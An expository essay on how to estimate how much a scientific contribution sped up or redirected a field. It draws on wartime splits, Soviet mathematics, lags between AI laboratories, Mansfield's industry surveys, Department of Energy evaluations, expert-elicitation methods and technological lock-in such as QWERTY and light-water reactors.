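Wars can separate whole scientific communities, which gives researchers far more cases to compare. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied how the First World War divided scientists between the Allies and the Central Powers, and the effects of that split. Governments and scientific societies cancelled international conferences or limited them to one side. Clancy notes that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted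 their German and Austrian colleagues.

Iaria and colleagues collected papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. After 1914, the share of citations that went to recent work from the opposing side fell by 0.22 relative to citations of work from the home country, a drop of about 85 per cent. It is more likely that scientists had not seen the recent work than that they refused to cite it, because a patriotic boycott should also have reduced citations to the other side's pre-war papers, and those did not fall disproportionately.

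The two sides also began to work on different topics. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles using a program that recognises related words. The similarity between papers from opposing sides fell by half a standard deviation relative to the similarity between papers from the same country. According to Clancy, the gap widened each year until the end of the war and then stopped growing, but the two sides did not fully converge again.

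The two sides' paper titles drifted apart, which is evidence of redirection, because the titles should have stayed similar if both sides had been making the same discoveries in parallel. But they could also have drifted apart because one side was following the same path a year or two behind. An estimator could check by comparing Allied papers from 1917 with German ones from 1915. If they matched much better than papers from the same year, at least some of the apparent divergence would be delay. The war itself may also have changed scientists' topics, since both sides recruited prominent chemists to develop poison gas.

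The study offers clearer evidence that isolation slowed work. Before the war, American biochemists relied heavily on the best research from the Central Powers, while American biologists relied more on American research. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. The result holds when the researchers leave out chemists or allow for the war affecting fields differently.

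If papers were a fair measure of progress, a group working at 70 per cent of its usual rate would fall three years behind over a decade. That would be the delay for a whole field that lost access to many discoveries at once, so it doesn't measure how long the field would have waited for any particular one.

### Soviet and American mathematics

The Soviet Union restricted its mathematicians' contact with the West for most of the period from 1922 to 1992. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) describes how officials opened letters to and from abroad and controlled what scientists could publish. Soviet and Western mathematicians hardly ever wrote papers together before 1990.

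Soviet and American mathematicians specialised in very different subjects. Between 1984 and 1989, Soviet mathematicians published 0.33 papers for each American one overall, but the ratio was 1.4 in integral equations and 0.06 in statistics.

Borjas and Doran attribute much of this to a few influential people. Andrey Kolmogorov did important work on probability from the 1930s and attracted talented students such as Vladimir Arnold, who opened up further areas. In the United States in the 1950s, John Milnor and Raoul Bott developed ideas about the topology of manifolds, or curved spaces of any dimension. Their students produced a body of work that Soviet mathematicians never replicated. If a field hasn't produced something after more than 30 years, it may be developing in a different direction, not just more slowly.

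Soviet and American mathematics also differed for reasons other than influential teachers. Soviet mathematicians had less money for computers, which probably explains why they did relatively little computer science. Lawrence Shepp, an American mathematician who knew Soviet colleagues from the 1960s, told Borjas and Doran that statistics was politically dangerous in the Soviet Union because it meant handling sensitive data. Conditions in the two countries would have differed even if Milnor and Bott had never worked, so the Soviet record is an imperfect guide to what American mathematics would have become without them.

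Some cases suggest long delays. Clancy recounts how Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had struggled with a problem for 20 years and found no American who could help. He then asked a visiting Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet researchers had studied such problems extensively. Other important results appeared on both sides much more quickly. In 1971, Stephen Cook in Toronto published the theory of NP-completeness, which shows that thousands of difficult computing problems are essentially equivalent. Leonid Levin independently published a version in the Soviet Union in 1973.

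After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated. Borjas and Doran found no sign that they greatly increased the total amount of mathematics produced. One might expect a large increase if they had brought many important results that were unknown abroad. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas had already crossed the border or been discovered on both sides.

The totals are weak evidence for this, because university jobs and journal pages were limited. American mathematicians whose work overlapped with the newcomers' published less, and some moved to less prestigious universities or stopped publishing. The totals could therefore have stayed the same even if the Soviet papers were full of new ideas. American mathematicians also began to cite Soviet work much more often, which suggests they found something useful in it. The isolation had never been complete,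 since Western societies had published English translations of leading Soviet journals for decades.

Clancy proposes a study that would measure delay more directly. Researchers could take the 100 most cited Soviet papers that did not reach the West and check how many had a Western counterpart. The dates of those counterparts would give a distribution of counterfactual delays. Soviet results with no counterpart by 1992 would also have to be included, as delays of at least the time from their discovery to 1992. Leaving them out would make the estimated average delay too short, for the same reason that declassified secrets are a biased sample.

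### Lags between AI laboratories

AI laboratories compete closely and often keep their methods secret, so people sometimes use the lag between them to estimate how far ahead one of them is. The replication of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, is an early example. In 2022, Ben Cottier studied how other groups came to build similar models and concluded that the main obstacles were limited access to computing power and then a shortage of engineering expertise.

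The length of the lag depends on which dates one compares. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) trained a larger model, Gopher, in November and December 2020 but didn't announce it until December 2021. Gopher therefore lagged OpenAI's paper by about seven months if one counts to the end of training, or 19 months if one counts to the announcement. Meta released OPT-175B, an open model that it had built to match GPT-3, in May 2022, two years after OpenAI's paper.

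None of these figures measures how much later a similar model would have appeared without OpenAI's work. OpenAI's paper saved the followers time by giving the model's size, describing its design and training data, and showing that simply making a language model larger gave it useful new abilities. Without that evidence, some of them might not have spent millions of dollars on a similar model.

Current lags are shorter. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind closed ones. A company can use this estimate directly to predict how long its product will stay ahead of free alternatives, since it expects its rivals to learn from its work. But the estimate doesn't show when open models would have reached the same level without the closed ones, because their developers can learn from closed models.

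Published results are one reason. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it withheld most of the method but showed that performance improved with more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable open model, R1, four months later, in January 2025. DeepSeek already had relevant work under way, so it is hard to tell how much time the announcement saved. As with Ellis and Merkle, much of the help can come from knowing that something works.

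Staff also carry unpublished knowledge between companies. Several people who worked on GPT-3, including the first author of its paper, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021, so Anthropic's later models aren't evidence of how quickly a group with no connection to OpenAI would have succeeded.

A follower can even train its model on a rival's outputs. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. The follower then needs less human-written training material and less experimentation, but it can't begin until the rival's model exists. Without the rival, the follower would have to find another source or do the work itself, so the observed lag between the two could be much shorter than the delay the rival's absence would have caused.

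Comparing dates can overstate how far a company was behind its rival. A company that sees a rival succeed may rent the rival's model instead of training its own, although it would have trained one if the rival had not existed. It then has no date to compare, or a very late one. A company may also finish a model and hold it back, as DeepMind did with Gopher.

The comparison between open and closed models also doesn't measure how much removing one company would have delayed the field. If a leading closed laboratory had never existed, another closed laboratory might have reached the same level before any open one. The delay could then be less than four months, unless the second laboratory had also relied on the first one's published work.

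Better evidence may exist inside the companies. If two laboratories developed the same training technique while each kept it secret, their dated code and internal reports would allow a comparison like the one between GCHQ and Stanford. An estimator would still have to check whether anyone had moved between the laboratories. The companies are unlikely to release the records while the technique gives them an advantage, so the first cases to become public will probably be ones where rivals caught up quickly.

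## How are experts asked how long the delay would have been?

Groups that work on the same problem in isolation are rare, and their records may stay secret for decades. So for most contributions, estimating the delay in years requires asking people who know the field. Expert elicitation is a planned way of doing this, in which experts give numerical judgements and say how uncertain they are. The best-known attempt to estimate such a delay was a survey of American companies.

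### Mansfield's survey

The economist Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, surveyed a random sample of 76 large companies in seven industries, including drugs, chemicals and oil. He asked senior research executives about the new products and processes their companies had introduced between 1975 and 1985. They estimated what share would have been delayed by at least a year, or never developed, without academic research from the previous 15 years. The answers averaged 11 per cent for products and 9 per cent for processes. Drug companies gave the highest figures, 27 and 29 per cent, and oil companies the lowest, at 1 per cent for both.

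The executives thought these innovations would have been delayed by an average of at least nine years. Mansfield attributes much of this delay to weak incentives. Companies often saw no direct use for the kind of research academics were doing, and when they did, they often couldn't keep the profits from it.

The nine-year figure applies only to innovations that the executives had picked out as facing a substantial delay. If the other 89 per cent of products would have arrived on time, the average delay across all new products would have been about one year (0.11 × 9). The nine-year figure also describes an extreme case in which all academic research stops for good and nobody does similar work elsewhere. Closing one university would have caused a much shorter delay, since other universities would have made many of the same discoveries.

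The executives in the survey were giving credit to other people, so they had less reason to exaggerate than the academics themselves. But they were not entirely neutral, because their companies benefit from taxpayer-funded research. Mansfield also admits that nobody can completely rule out that industrial or government scientists would have supplied the missing knowledge.

Mansfield (1998), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, repeated the survey with 77 companies for 1986 to 1994, replacing the oil industry with machinery. He describes the overall results as "very similar", although some industries changed a good deal. This suggests that executives answer the question consistently, but both groups could have made the same misjudgement.

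### From a delay to a rate of return

Mansfield used the delay to estimate what society earns on its spending on academic research. Products reached the market about seven years after the academic finding they depended on, so research in year 0 starts to pay off in year 7. He cut the executives' nine years to eight to be cautious. Without the research, companies would then have introduced the same products in year 15, and only the benefits in years 7 to 14 count as a return on it. If C is the cost of one year's research and X is the yearly benefit, the rate of return is the value of i that solves

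X × [1/(1 + i)⁷ + 1/(1 + i)⁸ + … + 1/(1 + i)¹⁴] = C

With Mansfield's estimates of X and C, the return i is 28 per cent. He called this figure very tentative, but added that his findings would "change relatively little" if the delay were much shorter, for example three years. His table of alternative assumptions omits that case, but readers can calculate it from the equation. A return of 28 per cent implies that X is about 1.43 times C. With the same ratio and a three-year delay, only the benefits in years 7 to 9 count, and the return falls to 20 per cent.

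| Assumed delay | Benefits counted | Rate of return | Benefit per dollar, discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Year 7 | 5% | $1.20 |
| 3 years | Years 7–9 | 20% | $3.40 |
| 5 years | Years 7–11 | 25% | $5.50 |
| 8 years | Years 7–14 | 28% | $8.40 |
| Never developed | Year 7 onwards | Just under 30% | $40 |

Lengthening an already long delay barely changes the rate of return, because at 28 per cent interest a dollar of benefit in year 14 is worth only about 3 cents in year 0. The last column uses a much lower discount rate, so cutting the delay from eight years to three removes 60 per cent of the benefit there.

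So Mansfield's remark is fair if the question is whether academic research pays at all. But his 28 per cent return is almost no evidence for a delay of eight years, since a delay of five years, or an endless one, would have given nearly the same return. He put the chance that the return exceeds 15 per cent at 97.5 per cent, but that accounts only for sampling error in the choice of companies, not uncertainty about the delay, and if the true delay was one year, the return was 5 per cent.

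President George H. W. Bush's administration cited the 28 per cent figure when it asked Congress for more money for basic research. A House committee then asked the Congressional Budget Office to examine the figure. Webre (1993), in *A Review of Edwin Mansfield's Estimate of the Rate of Return*, found the method sensible and often cautious, but concluded that the uncertainties at each step add up. He advised readers to treat the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The figure is an average over all academic research, so it doesn't show what an extra dollar would earn.

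Webre called the question about delay "very subjective", because it is notoriously hard to say how long research will take. He thought slightly different wording could have produced quite different answers. An estimator who quotes Mansfield's 11 per cent should therefore quote the question too. An earlier study found that about 7 per cent of innovations in the same industries came from inventions conceived at universities. Mansfield's figures were higher partly because he also counted research that a company needed but that did not supply the invention. Webre considered this definition closer to how the economy works.

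### The five-year rule

In *Energy Research at DOE* (2001), a committee of the US National Research Council evaluated programmes on energy efficiency and fossil fuels that the US Department of Energy had run since 1978. The committee avoided the question of how long the delay would have been by generally assuming that a successful programme had brought its technology to market five years early. If a product went on sale in 1992, the committee assumed that it would have gone on sale in 1997 without the programme.

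The report's chapter on method, the National Academies' *Framework for the Study*, gives the reasons. The committee wanted a "uniform, conservative standard" for comparing its 39 case studies. It expected private companies to develop any profitable technology eventually, and considered longer projections speculative. It made exceptions only in rare cases where it seemed very likely that nobody else would ever have developed the technology.

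The committee also required evaluators to compare each technology with the "next best alternative", meaning the best proven product a buyer could have chosen instead. For example, they had to compare a new type of coal plant with a state-of-the-art coal or gas plant, not with the average plant in use. Suppose the average plant produces electricity for 8 cents a unit, the best plant on the market for 6 cents, and the new one for 5 cents. The programme saved 1 cent a unit during the five years, not 3, because buyers could have saved the other 2 cents without it. This rule is useful whatever delay an estimator assumes.

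The five-year figure is harder to defend. The rule overstates the delay fivefold if a private company was one year behind, and counts only a quarter of the delay if the nearest rival was 20 years behind. The committee's own evidence suggests that the department's influence varied widely. The committee judged the department's contribution influential or dominant in nine of the 22 most important innovations in these areas since 1978. It also acknowledged that a programme might speed up a technology by more than five years, or have a different effect, such as making a product good enough for more people to buy.

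Assuming five years isn't always cautious, either. In the structural biology races described earlier, the losing team's structure came out only about four months after the winner's. The committee added up benefits without discounting them, so its totals depend much more on the assumed delay than Mansfield's rate of return does.

With a fixed rule, a programme's managers can't argue for a more flattering number, and a reader who disagrees with five years can easily substitute another figure. For ranking programmes by their yearly benefits, this may be better than 39 guesses, each made in a different way. But the rule can't show which programme advanced its field the most, because it assigns five years to nearly all of them.

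### Asking about solar panels

Later evaluators of the Department of Energy's work went back to asking experts. For *Retrospective Benefit-Cost Evaluation of DOE Investment in Photovoltaic Energy Systems*, O'Connor, Loomis and Braun (2010) interviewed people from solar companies, academic experts and scientists at the department's laboratories, and asked how solar panels would have developed without the department's money, expertise and testing facilities. From the answers, they estimated that one project, which ran from 1975 to 1985, had sped up development by 12 years, meaning that the industry would otherwise have needed 22 years to make the progress it made in those ten.

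The estimated lead varied by milestone. Manufacturers introduced a five-year warranty in 1982, and O'Connor and colleagues estimate that without the project they would have done so in 1990, eight years later. They estimate a 12-year delay for the 20-year warranty, from 1990 to 2002. The lead grew because they modelled the project as making the field progress 2.2 times as fast, which increases the lead for as long as the project lasts and then leaves it constant. An evaluator who used the same interviews but considered only the five-year warranty would have reported a lead of eight years instead of 12.

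O'Connor and colleagues also repeated the calculation with delays of 10 and 15 years, which shows how much the result depends on the estimate. Repeating the calculation doesn't address the possibility that all the interviewees were wrong in the same direction. Many worked for companies that the department had funded, and those companies also supplied the estimates of what panels would have cost without its help. They knew the technology well, but they had reasons to think highly of the programme. It would also have been useful to interview engineers in Japan, where the government began funding solar research in 1974. If Japanese companies would have made reliable panels by the mid-1980s anyway, American buyers could have imported them.

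The Department of Energy's *Evaluating Realized Impacts of DOE/EERE R&D Programs* (2014), a guide for evaluators, lists how many years a programme accelerated a technology by as one of the results to report. It calls its approach a significant improvement on the National Research Council's. Part of the approach comes from the Advanced Technology Program, through which the US government shared the cost of companies' riskier research in the 1990s and 2000s. Evaluators study a few successful projects in detail, then compare their benefits with the cost of the whole portfolio, including the failures.

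The Advanced Technology Program also asked companies how much time its awards had saved them. In 1997 Frances Laidlaw reported on interviews with companies in 28 projects that the program had begun funding in 1991. Nearly all said that the award had shortened their research, typically by about half, or about three years. These answers concern how quickly each company finished its own project. If a competitor was a year behind, an award that saved the company three years advanced the field by one year.

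Since 2010, the department's office for energy efficiency and renewable energy has commissioned seven evaluations of this kind. Dowd's *Summary of Seven Economic Return-on-Investment Impact Evaluation Studies* puts their combined benefits at $638 billion, against programme costs of $13.6 billion, in undiscounted 2024 dollars. Dowd calls the results conservative because the evaluators counted all of each portfolio's costs but only some of its benefits. The results are conservative only if the evaluators did not overstate how much the programmes sped up progress. The office also chose portfolios that appeared to have had significant successes, so the results are a poor guide to its research as a whole.

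### Designing the questions

A good question specifies what to remove from history and which date to estimate. For example, an expert might be asked, "Suppose Hale's team had broken up on 1 January 2010 and its funder had spent the money on other kidney research. In what year would anyone have published a blood test that detects at least 80 per cent of early cases?" The estimator then subtracts the actual date from the answer herself. Asking "How many years did Hale's team save?" presupposes that the team saved some, and leaves each expert to decide what to remove and which date to use.

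The estimator should ask for a range as well as a best guess. A common method is to ask for the three years by which the expert thinks there is a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance that the test would have existed. If the answers are 2014, 2017 and 2026, the delay has a median of 4 years and a 90 per cent range of 1 to 13. A single guess of four years would leave out the possibility of a long wait, which may account for much of the value of Hale's work. It helps to ask for the early and late dates first, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. She should ask separately how likely it is that nobody would ever have developed the test.

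The choice of experts matters as much as the wording. Hale's colleagues know which steps were difficult, but people tend to overstate the effect of work they contributed to. The group abroad knows how far its own work had got. Specialists who never worked on the test have less at stake. A member of a grant panel may remember rejected applications that the other experts have not seen.

Variety is worth more than numbers. If each expert's estimate is typically off by s years, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates is typically off by

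s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose each expert's estimate of the delay is typically off by 4 years. If ten experts' errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates is typically off by 1.3 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all trained in the same few laboratories, the average is typically off by 3.0 years, and asking 40 such experts only reduces that to 2.9. Replacing some of the ten with people who have different information would help more.

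Experts should give their first answers separately, before a senior colleague's opinion can influence them. Each should receive the same file of dated evidence, such as preprints, grant applications and notebooks, so that they don't disagree just because they remember different things. It also helps to ask experts how they arrived at a date. An expert who says the contribution would otherwise have come in 2017 can explain who would have started the work, when, and how long it would have taken. The others can check those claims against the file, and everyone can revise their answers in private.

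This evidence is easiest to collect during the project. The Department of Energy (2025) advises staff to plan any likely evaluation, and the data it will need, at the outset. A funder could also ask rival groups every year how close they think they are to the same result. Their answers would be free of hindsight, though they might be reluctant to reveal their progress.

Finally, the estimator has to combine the answers. Suppose one expert is almost sure the group abroad would have finished by 2015, and another is almost sure nobody would have finished before 2022. Averaging their best guesses might give 2019, a date both consider unlikely. Averaging their probabilities preserves both possibilities and shows that the estimate depends on how close the group abroad was to finishing.

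### Giving better experts more weight

One well-known way to combine several experts' judgements is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed. Experts first make private judgements and then discuss them with a trained facilitator. Together they agree on the probabilities that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. This makes good use of what each person knows, but it depends on the facilitator keeping confident speakers from dominating.

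Roger Cooke's classical model tests the experts instead. Besides the questions of interest, they answer ten or more "seed" questions from their field whose answers the organiser knows but they do not. For each question, they give the values they think the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, the truth should fall in these intervals 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time, respectively.

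The organiser compares these expected shares, pₖ, with the actual shares, sₖ, by calculating

I = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where an interval that contains no answers adds zero. I is zero if the shares match exactly, and grows as they diverge. The accuracy score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. With N seed questions, the organiser finds it by comparing 2NI with a standard statistical distribution, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. For ten questions, two experts might do as follows:

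| | Truth below the 5% value | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% value | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B claimed to be 90 per cent sure each time, but the truth fell outside the stated range in six cases out of ten. An expert could get a good accuracy score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies it by a second score that rewards narrow ones. The product is the expert's weight, and the organiser can exclude anyone whose accuracy score falls below a set threshold. Differences in accuracy usually affect the weight far more than differences in width, so Expert B would have almost no influence.

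Researchers have tested the method by using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to check the combined answers. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke reported that performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. In 2008, Robert Clemen tested 14 earlier studies in a different way and found only a slight advantage, which could have been due to chance. The method probably helps, though much of the favourable evidence comes from the person who developed it. A less disputed finding is that most experts are overconfident. In the studies that Colson and Cooke collected, about 70 per cent of the experts had accuracy scores below 0.05.

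### Finding questions with answers

With both methods, the estimator can test experts only on related questions, because nobody can observe when the advance would have come without the contribution. She then has to assume that experts who do well on those questions also estimate this date well.

The estimator can test experts with questions similar to the one about delay. If she has a rival's notebook that the experts haven't seen, she can ask how far that rival had got by 2012. She can also ask how long comparable projects took, or when the field will reach a milestone that is due in the next year or two. These questions test whether an expert knows who was working on what and how quickly research usually moves, but not whether the expert can predict who would have taken up a problem if the leading team had dropped it.

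Large funding programmes can provide a closer test. Resources for the Future's *Tracking and Evaluation of Research, Development, and Demonstration Programs* notes that evaluators often use randomised trials or similar methods to compare outcomes with and without a programme. A funder with hundreds of applicants could ask experts to predict how much sooner projects that narrowly won a grant would finish than projects that narrowly missed one, then measure the actual difference. This would test experts' predictions about the average applicant's project, but not about when a whole field would reach a particular result.

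Structural biologists surveyed about their risk of being scooped overestimated it about threefold, which gives an idea of the errors such tests might reveal. An expert who overestimates a constant rediscovery rate threefold will estimate a third of the true delay, or four years when the true delay is 12. Tripling every estimate to correct for this would be rash, because the survey asked scientists about their own risk of being beaten to publication, and outsiders judging someone else's work may make different errors. Widening the range around each estimate is easier to justify.

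Mansfield didn't ask his executives any questions of this kind, but he could have asked when the products they were developing would go on sale and, a few years later, compared their answers with the actual dates. If most of the products had taken twice as long as the executives expected, he would have had some evidence that they underestimate how long research takes, and that nine years was too short.

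## How can a change of direction be told from a change of date?

An expert who names the year in which someone else would have made a discovery assumes that someone would have made it. That assumption is wrong if the contribution changed the field's direction. Hale's blood test, for example, would be a change of direction if, without it, hospitals would have bought ultrasound scanners and kept using them.

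Three tests help to tell a redirection from a speed-up.

| Test | Question | Observation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Would the two paths have met later? | Where groups that started on the other path ended up |
| Substitution | Would the other method have done the same job? | A comparison of both methods after similar effort on each |
| Persistence | Would the field keep its choice if it could choose again cheaply? | What newcomers choose when they have no equipment, training or partners to match |

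Suppose hospitals that started with scanners would have moved to blood tests by 2025. The blood test then has a counterfactual date, and the delay is 12 years. Groups that worked separately provide the best evidence of whether different paths converge. But if their work diverged, as that of Allied and German scientists did in the First World War, the estimator still has to judge whether it would eventually have converged.

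The substitution test shows how much a redirection matters by comparing the method a field adopted with one it could have used instead. If scanners find the same cases as early as the adopted method does, patients would have lost little by getting scanners instead. The same question arises for RLHF, which has several possible substitutes. The comparison can easily be unfair to the alternative, which has usually had much less work put into it.

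Persistence is harder to interpret. If new clinics with neither technology choose the blood test, it is probably better, and hospitals that had started with scanners would have had a reason to switch to it. That suggests a speed-up, as long as they could have afforded the switch. If new clinics choose scanners, the older hospitals are keeping the blood test only because they have already paid for the equipment. Their choice then depends on which technology came first, which makes a redirection more likely.

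### How early choices become fixed

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) explains how increasing returns can leave a field stuck with one of several methods. A method has increasing returns if it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. This happens because its users find its faults, write software for it and teach it to their students.

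Suppose laboratories choose between methods A and B one at a time, in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B. A laboratory gets 10 points from the method it prefers or 8 from the other, plus 1 point for every laboratory that already uses the method it picks. If the two totals are equal, it picks the method it prefers.

If the first three laboratories happen to prefer A, all three choose it. The fourth prefers B, which would give it 10 points, but A now gives it 8 + 3 = 11, so it chooses A too. Every later laboratory also chooses A, and A's lead keeps growing. The methods are equally good and only the order of arrival decides between them, so the whole field would have ended up with B if the first three laboratories had preferred it.

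In this example a lead of three settles the matter. While A is ahead by L laboratories, with L between −3 and 3, the chance that it wins is

(3 + L) / 6

The chance that method A wins is 50 per cent at the start, 67 per cent after one laboratory has chosen it, and 83 per cent after two have. On average, nine laboratories choose before one method wins.

One early adopter has so much influence here because each adoption adds a lot compared with the laboratories' own preferences. Puffert's survey of this research, *Path Dependence*, gives a version of Arthur's example in which each adoption adds only 0.1 points. A method then needs a lead of more than 20 adopters to win, which takes 441 adopters on average. The first adopter raises its method's chance of winning only from 50 to 52 per cent. A claim that one person set a field's direction is therefore more plausible if the field was small and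 its members gained a lot from using the same method.

Many choices don't have increasing returns. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as it spreads because builders use the best dam sites first. Other sources of power then become attractive, and accidents in the order of adoption average out. Much of science also lacks increasing returns. Laboratories gain from sharing a file format or a strain of mouse, but a protein's structure is the same however many people believe it, so a field is more likely to get locked into a method than into a finding.

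A field can also get locked into the worse method. In another of Arthur's examples, which Puffert reproduces, method A is worth 10 to its first user and 0.1 more for each previous adoption. Method B starts at 4 but gains 0.3 each time. Everyone prefers A when their turn comes, so nobody tries B. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if those users had adopted it instead.

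The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that a company that owned B could prevent this at a profit by paying early users to adopt B and charging later users more. On Arthur's numbers, payments totalling about 63 points to the first 20 users would be enough. But the company would have to know in advance that B would improve faster, and Puffert points out that people rarely know this about a new technology. Scientists also tend to publish their methods for anyone to use, so no owner could earn the money back, and a funder would have to make the payments instead.

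### Keyboards and reactors

The best-known story of lock-in comes from *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). Christopher Sholes spent about six years improving a typewriter whose metal typebars tended to jam. He rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming, and had something close to the QWERTY layout by 1873, when Remington took over manufacture. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals soon sold typewriters without typebars, which did not need QWERTY. Some used a layout called Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

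David's explanation is that touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's keyboard. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, and typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. The other manufacturers adopted QWERTY because typists could not easily change their habits and keys were cheap to change.

David also thought the industry had chosen the wrong layout. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the Dvorak layout, patented in 1932, paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, rejected this evidence and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments were dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent, too little to make retraining worthwhile.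 Puffert also reports that the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimated the advantage at about 10 per cent.

This reply weakens the claim that QWERTY is a bad keyboard more than the claim that early events selected it. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the role of typing schools. They argued that other manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but did not show that any had done so at the time. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and disputes that the layout was an accident. He finds that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, efficiently solved the problems their designers and users faced.

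QWERTY is probably a redirection with a small effect. Sholes seems to have determined which keys people would press for the next 150 years without much affecting how fast they type. The path with QWERTY and the path with another layout show no sign of converging, but the persistence test has never been applied fairly. A computer can switch layouts in seconds, but its user still has to learn the new one and then use other people's keyboards.

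The choice may have mattered far more with nuclear reactors. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that this design won because it was adopted early and developed heavily, although experts considered it inferior to others. According to Puffert, engineers adapted it from the reactors in American submarines. The US government hurried it into civilian use during the Cold War to show that nuclear technology had peaceful purposes, and by the time others had developed their designs, engineers knew far more about light water. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate in the early years of civilian nuclear power.

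Canada has produced electricity for decades with reactors that use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, so at least one substitute for light water works. Showing that a substitute would have been better is much harder, because Cowan's argument requires comparing light water with what the other designs would have become after the same spending and experience, and nobody has built those reactors.

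Evidence from convergence is also ambiguous. France and Britain both started with gas-cooled reactors, and France turned to light water around 1970. Light water may have been the better design, one that would have won anyway, or France may have been responding to the American lead, since American companies had already built and improved many light-water reactors by then. Other groups' convergence on the same choice is good evidence of a speed-up only if the early choice didn't attract them.

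In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that markets are very unlikely to leave in place a mistake that people could profitably correct. They distinguish such mistakes from harmless effects of history and from mistakes that nobody could have foreseen or could now afford to correct. Puffert offers a possible counterexample in the small coal wagons that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. According to research by the historian Peter Scott, which Puffert cites, larger wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But many companies owned the small wagons, regulations protected them, and a railway would have saved little until most of them were gone. Change came only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines.

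David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, called this classification of limited use for studying history. It is also of limited use for estimating what a contribution did. Whether people could profitably switch today matters to a government considering intervention, but an estimator needs to know what the field would have used if the early events had been different. That could be another design even if switching now would waste money.

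### When a leading scientist dies

Keyboards and reactors are single cases that economists picked because they were striking. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied how individuals influenced hundreds of research areas. From a list of nearly 13,000 elite American life scientists, they identified 452 who died while still active in research. They used a program that finds articles on closely related topics to divide each scientist's work into small subfields. They then compared these subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist had lived.

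After a scientist's death, former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the subfield, while outsiders, who had never worked with the scientist, published about 8.6 per cent more. Outsiders write most of the papers in a typical subfield, so their increase can outweigh the collaborators' decrease. If collaborators had been writing 20 papers a year and outsiders 80, the subfield would lose about 4 papers a year and gain about 7.

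The outsiders' additional papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many of the authors came from other areas, not from the dead scientist's established competitors. Few of the scientists who died could have blocked rivals directly, for example by sitting on a committee that awarded grants. Azoulay and his co-authors concluded that outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still active. Outsiders were also less likely to enter where the remaining researchers were close-knit.

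This is better evidence of redirection than any single story, because the comparison subfields show what would probably have happened if the scientist had lived. The newcomers also drew on different sources, which suggests that they were not just finishing the leader's projects. But the average change is modest, and the study can't show whether the new work led to conclusions that the old group would have reached a few years later. Some of the newcomers would otherwise have written papers on other subjects, so those subjects lost part of what the subfield gained.

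The comparison also measures only the effect that a scientist's continued presence would have had after the date of her death. A scientist who died in 1990 had already published her discoveries, trained her students and helped to decide which questions the subfield studied. Most claims of credit are about the difference she made by entering the subfield at all, which could be much larger or much smaller.

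### Could successful science have gone differently?

Philosophers have argued about whether a whole science could have taken a different direction. Inevitabilists hold that any successful investigation of the same subject would eventually reach results equivalent to ours, while contingentists hold that a different science could have been just as successful. Ian Hacking set out the dispute in these terms in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999).

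Inevitabilists often challenge contingentists to produce a different but equally successful physics. Contingentists answer that thousands of people spent a century building the physics we have, and nobody has put comparable effort into an alternative. The same problem arises with reactors, where the losing designs never received equal development. The absence of a rival physics is therefore only weak evidence that none is possible.

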